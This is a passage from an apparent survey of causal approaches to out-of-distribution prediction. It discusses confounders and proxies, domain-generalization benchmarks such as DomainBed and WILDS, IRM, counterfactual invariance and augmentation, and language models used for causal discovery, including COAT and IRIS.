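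A simpler version shows how this affects prediction. Let X := U + noise and Y := X − 2U + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The hidden variable U is 0 for everyone in the first training environment and 10 for everyone in the second. Within each environment, Y rises by 1 on average when X rises by 1. But X is generally higher and Y lower in the second environment, so pooled regression gives a slope of −0.92. The errors in a new environment where U is 20 are as follows.

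| Predictor | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Pooled regression on X | 6.0 |
| True effect of X, with the average intercept from training | 901 |
| Regression on X and the average X in each environment | 1.0 |

The pooled regression estimates the wrong direction for the effect but predicts far better than the true causal slope, because X also carries information about U. The third predictor does best because the average X in an environment is informative about U. Reddy and colleagues used similar summary statistics, such as means and quantiles, and recovered the right direction. A hospital could calculate such averages from its own patients without knowing their outcomes.

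Reddy and colleagues also make a general argument using mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth 1 bit. For a representation φ of the features and a prediction Ŷ, they show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½·[I(Y; E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is the information φ contains about the outcome within an environment. The terms in the bracket measure how the outcome, the features and the relations between them differ across environments. The last term is information in φ that the prediction does not use. Reddy and colleagues argue that the bracket equals zero when a hidden confounder affects both features and outcome. A model should then learn as much as it can about the relation within each environment, instead of looking only for a relation that is the same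 in all of them.

That step doesn't hold in general. In the example with U, X and Y each identify the training environment almost perfectly. If φ is X, the first two terms in the bracket are each about 1 bit and the other two are about 0, so the shift terms add a full bit. Environment-specific information helps in that example, but the argument doesn't prove that it always will.

The evidence for confounding in the real tasks is also weak. For seven of the eight tasks, Reddy and colleagues estimate the concept shift, I(Y; E | X), at about 2, but the true value can't exceed 1 bit when the outcome is yes or no. Even a correct estimate above zero wouldn't prove confounding, because the outcome's own mechanism might differ between environments. For example, states may have different rules about who can get food stamps. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suggest possible confounders.

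Still, some important causes are missing. The 25 features in the diabetes task don't include age, which affects the risk of diabetes and also affects marital status, blood pressure and cholesterol. Those three features can serve as proxies for age, which would help explain why a model that uses all the features does better.

A proxy can make predictions more stable even if it does not cause the outcome. In the lung cancer example, suppose that 90% of people in hazardous jobs own a hard hat, compared with 10% of everyone else. A model trained in the region where half of smokers have such jobs overstates the risk by 4 points in the region where a tenth do. Adding hard hat ownership as an input reduces the model's average error there to about 1.4 points. Reddy and colleagues prove that informative proxies reduce concept shift in their setting and find the same in simulations. But the proxy's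 relation to the confounder must be stable. In the earlier dementia example, a donepezil prescription is a proxy for neurodegeneration, but it made predictions less stable because clinics prescribe the drug at different stages.

### Two hospital cases that seem to favour causal methods

Nastl and Hardt point to two tasks in which other researchers see more promise for causal methods. One is predicting risk for pneumonia patients, where a model underestimated the risk for those with asthma. Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals in 23 US states to try to identify patients who could safely stay at home. Caruana and colleagues later used the asthma problem to argue for models that people can inspect, and Schulam and Saria used it to argue for causal models.

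The danger is real, but as Nastl and Hardt describe the case, the evidence for it is knowledge of hospital policy, not a comparison of two predictors on patients treated at home. Selecting causal features wouldn't have solved the problem, because asthma is a plausible cause of death from pneumonia and would have stayed in the model. Solving it required accounting for treatment in the model.

The other case is predicting which patients will die in hospital. Nestor and colleagues trained models on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its records system, and models that used the raw data became much less accurate. Models stayed surprisingly accurate when the researchers first grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts, so that different measurements of the same bodily quantity counted as one variable.

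Nastl and Hardt say that this may support causal modelling if the clinical concepts reflect causal relationships. But the grouping didn't separate causes of death from its effects or from mere correlates. It corrected for a change in how the hospital recorded its measurements, much like calibrating the monitors in the sepsis example. The result is good evidence that defining variables by what they measure helps, but only indirect evidence that predicting from causes does.

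### Newer tabular models

Tabular foundation models have become strong competitors to the decision trees and neural networks in Nastl and Hardt's study. Their developers pretrain them on huge numbers of other tables, many of them simulated from causal graphs. The model then takes a labelled training table as input and makes predictions without further training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models on three TableShift tasks: voting, childhood lead exposure and repayment of home loans. AUROC was generally lower in the new domain, by 0.003 to 0.060, and the drop was largest for lead exposure. As with older methods, models that did better in the training domain also tended to do better in the new one.

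Pretraining on simulated causal systems therefore doesn't remove the shift gap. But Loza and colleagues didn't compare causal features with the full set of features, so their study doesn't show whether Nastl and Hardt's main result holds for these models.

Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026), in *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, trained models on between 10,000 and about ten million cases from eight large datasets, most of which test a model on a later period than the one it trained on. With smaller training sets, accuracy on familiar and shifted data mostly improved together, but above roughly a million cases the two could diverge. When the researchers chose a neural network's settings using familiar data, more training data made its predictions worse on shifted data in several tasks, including weather and flight delays. Decision trees were less affected. These results complicate Nastl and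 Hardt's approach to choosing settings.

Several of Nastl and Hardt's tasks have more than a million records, so their selection rule may have understated how well some models could do in the new domain. It is unclear whether a different rule would help causal features more than the full set, since Rubachev and colleagues didn't compare the two. They found that validation data resembling the test period largely prevented the decline in neural networks. In another experiment with stronger shifts, 5,000 of these validation cases worked nearly as well as 40,000. Adding these cases to the input of foundation models also helped, but the models still got worse as the amount of older data grew.

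## Tests on photographs and text

Survey data have named variables, so researchers can at least argue about which ones are causes, but photographs and text don't come with such variables. Zhang and colleagues mention networks that associate wolves with snowy backgrounds, and malignant skin lesions with the rulers lying next to them. A network can pick up such cues from the pixels even if nobody recorded snow or rulers as variables, and a developer who wants to remove the cues has to find them first.

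### What the data leave out

Like photographs, text doesn't come with its variables labelled. For example, whether readers find a product review helpful may depend on its topic, tone and writing quality. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call listing all such variables "a herculean task". Language models can now extract some of them.

Environment labels are often missing or too coarse. Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes, has a hospital code for each image. The hospitals probably differ mainly in how they stain tissue, but they also differ in their patients and equipment. In natural language inference, a text task, a model judges whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Dranker, He and Belinkov tested IRM on this task in 2021. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald,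 Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that IRM helped little when genres of text served as the environments, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

Most image datasets also have few environments, while IRM may need more environments than there are spurious features. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) points out that five widely used image datasets have only four or six environments each. Text datasets can have more, and one collection of Amazon reviews treats each of 5,008 reviewers as a training environment.

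People also disagree about whether the label causes the content. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues treat a handwritten digit as an effect of the number its writer had in mind, whereas in Colored MNIST the label is a noisy consequence of the digit's shape. In text, a reviewer's opinion determines both the star rating and the words, so Veitch and colleagues treat the rating as a cause of the text. Votes on whether a review is helpful are instead an effect of the text, because they come from people who have read it. Other cases are less clear. Grunenwald and colleagues assume that a news article's content determines its category, but that a film's genre determines the content of its plot description. One could easily argue that a news article's category determines its content too, since a sports reporter knows the category before writing.

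No one knows the true causal graph for photographs or text, so researchers can't score a recovered graph as they can in a simulation. They usually measure accuracy in a new environment instead. This is an indirect test, because a method may fail for many reasons, and ordinary training may succeed because the shift was harmless.

### DomainBed

By 2020 many papers had reported methods that beat ordinary training on new image domains, but the papers used different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test called DomainBed, with seven datasets and nine methods, for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings of each method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

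They also compared rules for choosing the settings. One rule uses validation images from the training domains, and another uses images from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have. The table shows average accuracy in the held-out domains for five of the methods. CORAL and MMD both push a network's internal features towards the same distribution in every domain.

| Method | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test domain | All seven datasets, chosen on training domains | All seven datasets, chosen on test domain |
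|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0% | 58.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 51.8% | 70.2% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 52.0% | 61.2% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 51.7% | 57.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 51.8% | 63.4% | 66.8% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. IRM's large advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when the researchers couldn't use the test domain to choose IRM's settings. Even when they could, IRM's average on the other six datasets was 1.8 points below ERM's.

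ERM did better here than any method had in earlier papers. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it reached 85.7%, against a previous best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the images. Augmentation can itself remove spurious features, though the developer has to guess which features to vary. For example, a network trained on pictures of the same animal in many tints is less likely to rely on colour.

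Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted the value of some of the datasets. They asked why a network trained only on realistic images should be able to classify cartoons, when it would be easy to collect and label a few cartoons. They suggested images from different hospitals as a more realistic test.

### New hospitals, cameras and writers

*WILDS* (2020), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, is a set of ten datasets for testing models on distribution shifts that occur in practice. In one, a model has to detect tumours in lymph-node images from hospitals that were not in its training data. In another, it has to identify 182 animal species in pictures from automatic cameras, and it is tested on pictures from cameras in new places.

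| Task | ERM, familiar data | ERM, shifted data | CORAL, shifted | IRM, shifted | Group DRO, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospitals (accuracy) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Animals, new cameras (F1, out of 100) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Star ratings, new reviewers (accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers) | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Toxic comments (accuracy for the worst-served group) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

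In the last two rows, the figure for familiar data is an average over all reviewers or comments. The hospital results varied by six to eight points between runs, so the order of the methods there is uncertain. On the camera data, IRM scored half as much as ERM even though the training data came from more than 200 cameras, far more environments than in most image datasets. Training on many environments is evidently not enough for IRM to match ERM.

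The toxic comments are the exception. Comments that mention groups such as Muslims or gay people are a minority of the data, and a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. Group DRO gave such comments more weight, which raised the worst group's accuracy by 14 points. IRM and CORAL also improved on ERM, but Koh and colleagues attribute this to their versions of both methods sampling the minority groups more often, not to the invariance penalties.

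A model's accuracy can drop for reasons other than reliance on unstable features. A network that counts heads of wheat may do worse in a new region because the plants there grow closer together, which makes them harder to count. Koh and colleagues separated the two effects by training a second model on a mixture of old and new regions and testing both models on the same new images. The second model scored 63.3 and the first 49.6, so most of the difference came from the training data rather than from harder images.

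### Larger pretrained networks

The networks in DomainBed are small by current standards, and scores have since risen. On DomainNet, which contains images in several styles, ERM's accuracy in DomainBed was 41.2%. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists methods that reach 62.5% to 65.5% using versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images from the web. On TerraIncognita, a set of camera-trap photographs of animals, ERM scored 47.2% in DomainBed, and the top entry on HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Terraincognita* scores 69.6%.

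These results come from separate papers with different networks, so they are not a controlled comparison of methods, but they suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of method. With the same network, no method in DomainBed beat ERM on DomainNet by more than 1.3 points under any rule for choosing the settings, while the CLIP-based entries are more than 20 points higher. The top entry, PromptStyler, uses no images from the training domains ("source-free"), so it can't be learning what is invariant across them.

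Pretraining also makes the test easier. If a network was pretrained on web images that include sketches, sketches aren't a new domain for it, even when a benchmark holds them out. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this a leak of test information and recommends networks pretrained without labels.

Larger networks are not necessarily more robust for their level of accuracy either. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increases unwanted changes in images and finds that larger versions of one network, DeiT3, lose less accuracy. Their better accuracy on ordinary images explains this advantage. After correcting for it, the correlation between size and accuracy on the altered images was slightly negative, at −0.36.

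### Do these benchmarks test the causal claim?

When models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, the pattern is called accuracy on the line. It weakens the causal argument, because if models often relied on harmful spurious features, some of those most accurate on familiar data should do badly on shifted data.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the datasets are at fault. A shift reveals a model's reliance on a spurious feature only if that feature becomes bad enough at predicting the label. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, this requires the relation between the feature and the label to either reverse or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise.

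Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Suppose that half of the images show a collapsed lung, and that one model examines the lung and is right 80% of the time everywhere. Another model looks only for a tube. If 85% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube and 5% of the others do, the tube detector is right 90% of the time. At a second hospital, where only 70% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube, it is right 82.5% of the time. A benchmark that used this hospital would still rank the tube detector first and show accuracy on the line. The lung model ranks first only if the share of collapsed-lung patients with a tube falls below 65%. In an emergency department, where few patients have a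 tube yet, that share might be 10%, and the tube detector would be right 52.5% of the time.

Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most, including many in DomainBed and WILDS, still show accuracy on the line. This agrees with *Spawrious* (2023), which notes that most of these datasets contain no deliberate link between the environment and the label.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Does it test reliance on that feature? |
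|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | Yes, the relation reverses, but the images are artificial |
| Waterbirds and CelebA | Background behind a bird; sex of a person with blond hair | Yes, on rare combinations, but there is no new domain |
| Collapsed-lung X-rays | Chest tube | Yes, if the test images include untreated patients |
| CivilComments (the toxic comments) | Mention of a demographic group | Yes, if researchers report the worst group |
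| Most of the DomainBed image datasets | Style, place or camera | Mostly not, because more accurate models still do better |

The objection explains many of the results. CivilComments was the one dataset in WILDS where other methods clearly beat ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable? (2026)* makes a similar distinction between simple signals that shift strongly, as in Waterbirds, and the subtle, complex shifts in DomainBed, which are harder for invariance methods to exploit. Its test on Colored MNIST also suggests that the benefit shrinks with more training data. IRM beat ERM by three points with 500 training images but by only one point with 2,000.

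There is a risk of circularity, though, because ordinary training can never come out ahead if a benchmark counts only when ordinary training fails on it. Salaudeen and colleagues showed which datasets can detect reliance on spurious features, but not how often developers will face such shifts. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings (2021)* added artificial spurious signals to clinical data and found that other methods significantly outperformed ERM only when the signal was extreme. Even then, they did much worse than a model trained without the signal. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to find realistic cases.

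Averages may also hide failures within a dataset. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched common benchmarks for groups of test images on which models with higher training accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. Such a search will find some of these images by chance, so the more convincing evidence is that the images in each group were related in meaning.

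Other researchers want nearly the opposite from a benchmark. *NICO++ (2023)* presents its low concept shift as a strength, on the view that a good test changes the images but not the relation between images and labels. A benchmark could in principle satisfy both sides, because low concept shift doesn't rule out a harmful spurious feature. A clear photograph of a cow on a beach still shows a cow, so P(Y | X) for the whole image can stay the same while the relation between sand and cows reverses.

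### Several shifts at once

Most tests change one thing at a time. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, combined two changes by also rotating the digits in Colored MNIST by angles unrelated to the label. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Method | Only colour shifts | Only rotation shifts | Both shift |
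|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| MMD | 29.7% | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| MMD within each label | 29.4% | 62.3% | 32.2% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM is their own method. It chooses a constraint for each nuisance attribute according to how that attribute came to be related to the label, and the choice follows from d-separation. Let C be the features that cause the label Y, and let A be an attribute such as colour:

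- If the label causes the attribute, the path is C → Y → A. Conditioning on Y blocks it, so a good representation should be independent of A among cases with the same label.
- If a hidden variable U affects both, the path is C → Y ← U → A, and Y is a collider. The representation should be independent of A overall, and conditioning on Y would create a false association.
- If both influence which cases enter the data, the path is C → Y → S ← A, where S stands for selection. Conditioning on Y blocks it again.
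- If the attribute has nothing to do with the label, both constraints hold.

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint is right for every dataset. Wang and Veitch reached a similar conclusion for whole problems, but in Kaur and colleagues' setting, two attributes of the same image may need different constraints. For example, X-rays might differ in vertical position, which is unrelated to disease, and also show a mark that is more common among sick patients. A developer would have to know how the mark got there to choose the right constraint for it.

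The data can show whether an attribute is related to the label, but generally not which of the first three cases applies. Kaur and colleagues argue that people can often supply this information because it requires much less knowledge than a full causal graph. Still, 54% is a modest result on a task where guessing gets 50%. CACM also had an advantage because it used the recorded colour and rotation of each image, whereas methods such as IRM and MMD normally receive only an environment label. If the causes differ between environments, for example because more women attend one hospital, only constraints that also condition on the environment remain valid.

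Real photographs may contain several shortcuts that nobody has recorded. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma (2023)* raises the worry that suppressing one of them makes a network rely more on another. Its UrbanCars dataset therefore has two planted cues, the background and an object near the car, whereas Waterbirds tests only the background.

### Counterfactual invariance

With text, it is fairly easy to change one thing and see whether the prediction changes. If a model predicts how many readers will find a review helpful, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" arguably shouldn't matter. Veitch and colleagues turn this check into a definition. Let Z be the property that should not matter, here the sentiment, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z. Counterfactual invariance means that the prediction stays the same whichever value Z takes:

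f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Nobody observes the same review written by both a happy and an unhappy customer, so a developer can't directly check whether a predictor satisfies the definition. But any predictor that does must show a pattern that the developer can test for in ordinary data. As with CACM's constraints, the pattern depends on the graph.

Training then adds a penalty for breaking the appropriate pattern. If the text influences the label and a hidden variable links the label to Z, as with helpfulness votes, the penalty compares the distributions of predictions for positive and negative reviews. If the label causes the text, the penalty compares them within each label. The method needs data from only one environment, but it also needs a record of Z or a stand-in for it, such as the star rating for sentiment.

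Veitch and colleagues tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018, on Amazon reviews of clothing. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" so that the alteration correlated with the star rating, then switched the alteration in each test review. With the penalty that matches the graph, the predicted label changed in as few as 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the other penalty was 2.8%, and strong versions of that penalty badly reduced ordinary accuracy.

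They then used real sentiment as the spurious feature. In training, positive sentiment went with a low number of helpful votes, and the test sets varied this association until it reversed. Under the strongest reversal, the ordinary model did worse than chance. The matching penalty kept accuracy much steadier across the test sets but slightly lowered it on data like the training set. On a task where the label causes the text, the wrong penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty at all. The reviews are real, but the researchers set the strength of the association by choosing which reviews to include or how many votes counted as "helpful".

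Passing the statistical test doesn't prove that a predictor is counterfactually invariant, because the test applies to groups of reviews, while the definition applies to each review. Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic customer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore that extra detail, even if it would improve predictions on every website. Veitch and colleagues' proof that the invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error therefore requires further conditions, including that the spurious property adds no such useful information.

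### Training on edited text

Another approach is to have people write the missing counterfactuals, as Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). For natural language inference, people slightly edited either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis) so that a different label became correct. The text they left unchanged now appears with more than one label, so a model gains less by relying on it.

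| Training data | Accuracy on original pairs | On edited premises | On edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 8,300 pairs, most of them edited | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same number of examples, editing lowered the model's score by 4.3 points on the original pairs and raised it by 20 points on pairs with an edited premise. Training on sixty times as much unedited data still left the model ten points behind on edited premises, though it did better on edited hypotheses.

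A model that sees only the hypothesis shouldn't be able to judge whether it follows from the premise. But one trained on the original data was right 69% of the time, because people who write contradictions tend to use words like "not". Training on the combined data instead lowered its accuracy to 44%, which is good evidence that the edits weakened this shortcut. The gains in the table are weaker evidence of general robustness, since people produced the edited test pairs in the same way as the edited training pairs.

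Huang, Liu and Bowman addressed that question in a 2020 paper, cited by Veitch and colleagues, and found that edited data for this task generalized no better than unedited data. Joshi and He offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021). Suppose an editor turns "brilliant acting and a gripping plot" into "terrible acting and a gripping plot" and changes the label from positive to negative. The word "gripping" now appears with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it, even though it is a good sign of a positive review. Minimal edits make this problem likely because editors rely on a few simple changes.

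Automatic methods avoid the cost of human editors. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, replaced words they judged causal with their opposites and reversed the label. Classifiers trained only on the original text lost 10% to 37% in accuracy on counterfactuals written by people. Adding the generated text to the training data improved accuracy on those counterfactuals by 12% to 25%. Swapping opposites can leave other useful words unchanged, so Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, let a language model rewrite reviews more freely. In some settings, the looser rewrites worked better for sentiment classification than manual edits, both on familiar data and under shift.

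### Language models and planted shortcuts

Language models trained on far more text still pick up shortcuts. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models (2025)* lists shortcuts including negation words, overlap between two sentences, the position of an answer in a passage, and writing style. In November 2026, Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether IRM can remove such shortcuts and whether it matters how they arise. They planted shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film plots in three ways: the label caused the shortcut, a hidden variable caused both, or the selection of examples linked them. Each shortcut was stronger in one training environment than in the other and reversed in the test data.

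With the shortcut reversed, IRM was 7 to 58 points more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations, but it was 2 to 12 points less accurate on familiar data. When the label caused the shortcut in book reviews, for example, ERM's accuracy was 81% on familiar data and 12% after the reversal, compared with 76% and 67% for IRM. Even a small difference between the training environments was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut.

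They found the same with a shortcut already present in the data, the link between gender and profession in online biographies. They resampled the data so that 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other had the typical gender for their job, and reversed the pattern in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43% for ERM and 79% for IRM. The gain was larger when the two professions were similar, such as physician and nurse, because the rest of the biography then does less to distinguish them.

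These are the best results for IRM on text so far, and they fit the argument of Salaudeen and colleagues, since every test reversed the spurious relation. But Grunenwald and colleagues had to know the shortcut to build environments that exposed it. A developer with that knowledge could also label the affected groups and use Group DRO, which Grunenwald and colleagues did not test. They also kept the label frequencies equal across environments and trained only a final linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that a larger network, trained throughout, has more ways to satisfy IRM's penalty without becoming stable.

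Their last experiment used a cue that has some meaning of its own. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones. ERM was right 87% of the time when the actor matched the review's sentiment and 57% when he didn't. A heavy IRM penalty changed these figures to 73% and 67%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 76% to 72%. With a lighter penalty, IRM's overall accuracy on the test reviews was slightly higher than ERM's, but it was more sensitive to the names than with the heavy penalty.

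## Language models and experts as sources of causal structure

Discovery algorithms need a table of meaningful variables, and even with one they often leave the causes of an outcome undecided. Outside knowledge can help with both problems. In the lung cancer example, knowing the order of events settled the direction of edges that PC had left undirected. Experts have little time to supply this knowledge, so researchers now also ask language models, which are trained on much of what experts have written.

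A language model can judge the direction of causation between two named variables, such as smoking and cancer, in which case its output is used in place of data. It can also supply constraints or prior probabilities to a statistical algorithm, which then looks for a causal graph that fits both these and the data. Or it can convert documents or images into a table for the algorithm to analyse. In this last use it works more like a measuring instrument. It makes errors, but inferring the causal directions can be left to the algorithm.

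### Drawing a graph from names alone

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) tested pairwise prompting, in which a language model answers questions about two variables at a time. Covering 27 variables this way takes 351 questions, and the separate answers may form a cycle. PromptBN, the method in *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), requests the whole graph at once. It gives OpenAI's o3 model the name, description and distribution of each variable. The model returns the graph twice, once as a list of each variable's parents and once as a list of arrows. A program checks that the two lists match and contain no cycle, and requests a new graph if either check fails.

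The table shows the number of missing, extra or reversed edges on five standard test networks. An empty graph has one error for each edge in the true graph.

| Method | Data used | Asia | Cancer | Child | Insurance | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptBN | None | 0 | 0.6 | 21.6 | 35.6 | 41.8 |
| Pairwise prompting | None | 5.6 | 0 | 19.6 | 37.6 | 60.0 |
| PC | 100 cases | 9 | 4 | 20 | 51 | 46 |
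| GES | 100 cases | 8 | 4 | 40 | 72 | 50 |
| Empty graph | None | 8 | 4 | 25 | 52 | 46 |

PromptBN beats PC on four of the five networks. But with only 100 cases, PC and GES barely improve on an empty graph, and on Child and Alarm PromptBN doesn't improve on it much either. Its perfect score is on Asia, a small textbook network from 1988 whose graph has appeared in many publications, so the model may be reproducing it from its training data.

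Zhang and colleagues also tested three networks from a collection published in 2025, and they report that their contamination tests suggest reasoning rather than memorization. Li and Russo (2026) use a stricter control in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*. They generate a random graph and search CauseNet, a large database of causal claims extracted from web text, for real concepts with the same pattern of arrows. Among the matches, they prefer concepts that belong together, such as virus, fever and fatigue. They then give the graph random probabilities and simulate data from it. The whole graph is almost certainly absent from a language model's training data, even though each arrow may be described there.

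One method asks a language model which variables connect to a given variable, then repeats the question for each of those. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it recovered the well-known Asia and Cancer networks perfectly. On Li and Russo's random graphs, its F1 was 0.63 with five variables and 0.36 with 15, while a version of PC with 5,000 cases scored 0.60 and 0.62. Memorization may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results, because they used different language models and some of CauseNet's claims may be wrong. Still, a perfect score on a famous network is weak evidence of how well the method will work on an unfamiliar one.

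### COAT: variables from reviews

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, let a language model define and measure the variables but not draw the arrows. Their method, COAT, needs texts or images paired with a recorded outcome, such as reviews of apples with ratings:

1. A language model reads some of the reviews, grouped by rating, and proposes variables such as sweetness, each with a rule for scoring it 1, 0 or −1.
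2. A second model scores every review on every variable, which produces a table.
3. A discovery algorithm, usually FCI, finds which variables tell us something about the rating that the others don't.
4. COAT picks out the reviews whose ratings these variables explain worst and asks the first model for more variables.

Suppose each round has a probability p of producing a useful new variable, and each such variable supplies a share C of the information about the rating that is still missing. After t rounds, about (1 − C)^(tp) of the information missing at the start is still missing. If p and C are both 0.5, that is about 3% after ten rounds. The result assumes that the model can always produce another useful variable.

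The basic version of COAT looks for the rating's Markov blanket, which includes effects as well as causes. In the apple test, the blanket includes market potential, which the rating influences. A developer who expects a distribution shift would still need to know the causal directions to decide which variables to keep.

Liu and colleagues scored those arrows on 200 simulated reviews. With GPT-4o, COAT's F1 was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for pairwise prompting, and COAT did better with all ten language models they tried. But GPT-4 had written the reviews from a list of the true values, so other models could probably recover those values more easily than from real reviews.

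In a more informative test, the data contradicted common sense. In one simulated system, market potential influenced the rating instead of the other way round. When DeepSeek-V3 read samples and judged the edge directly, it got 10% of the edge's endpoints right, compared with 90% for COAT. With GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 0% and 60%. Liu and colleagues found that the models tended to assume the usual direction.

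Errors in scoring the reviews can still mislead the algorithm. Liu and colleagues argue that these errors are unrelated to the true attributes and therefore do little harm. Their test supports this for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 it gave a p-value of 0.03, which would normally count as evidence of a relation.

### IRIS: data from web searches

COAT starts from a dataset that someone has collected. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *IRIS*, start from nothing but a list of variable names, say smoking, cancer and pollution:

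1. **Collecting documents.** IRIS searches the web for pages that mention all the variables, then for pages that mention smaller combinations, down to single names.
2. **Extracting values.** GPT-4o reads each page and gives each variable a value. The result is a table with one row per page.
3. **Searching the table.** A statistical algorithm, GES in the main experiments, finds a graph.
4. **Checking the literature.** For each possible relation, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", IRIS searches academic sites. GPT-4o judges whether each document supports the claim, refutes it or has nothing to do with it.
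5. **Merging.** IRIS starts from the statistical graph, adds relations that the literature strongly supports and deletes those it strongly refutes. The merged graph may contain cycles.
6. **Proposing missing variables.** GPT-4o suggests further variables from the pages. IRIS keeps those with a confirmed relation to an original variable, along with those that appear with the original variables most often relative to chance. It can then repeat the whole process with the longer list.

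Each row of this table is a web page rather than a patient, so a correlation between smoking and cancer may reflect only that authors write about them together. The searches also select pages that mention several variables, which can create false associations, as hospital admission did for asthma and heart failure.

Feng and colleagues tested IRIS on six sets of variables, covering five health topics and car insurance, and had three experts draw the reference graphs. IRIS had an average F1 of 0.58, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o with retrieved documents but no statistical search. The advantage ranged from 0.16 for cancer to 0.02 for Alzheimer's disease. IRIS found between 36% and 58% of the arrows in the experts' graphs. These scores can't show that it discovers anything new, because the experts drew relations they already believed in and IRIS looks for the same relations in published work.

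Feng and colleagues tested the search for missing variables by deleting one variable at a time from known graphs. IRIS proposed the deleted variable in 59% of cases for the insurance graph, which has 27 variables, and in every case for the diabetes and obesity graphs, which have far fewer. Prompting with retrieved documents succeeded in 41% of the insurance cases and 75% of the diabetes and obesity cases.

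### Images and invented patients

*Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends COAT's approach to images combined with text. Its method, MLLM-CD, prompts the language model with pairs of cases that differ as much as possible, including pairs in which one case's image seems to clash with the other's text. These contrasts help the model find variables it would otherwise miss. On generated apple images and reviews, MLLM-CD's F1 for finding the right variables averaged 0.89 across four language models, compared with 0.53 for an adapted version of COAT.

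FCI then draws a graph, and the model tries to resolve the edges that FCI left undetermined. It might predict what else would change if a patient who smokes were a non-smoker, then generate a matching medical note and scan. A program discards generated cases that differ too much from the original or that change too many variables that should stay fixed under the current graph. The remaining cases join the real data for the next round.

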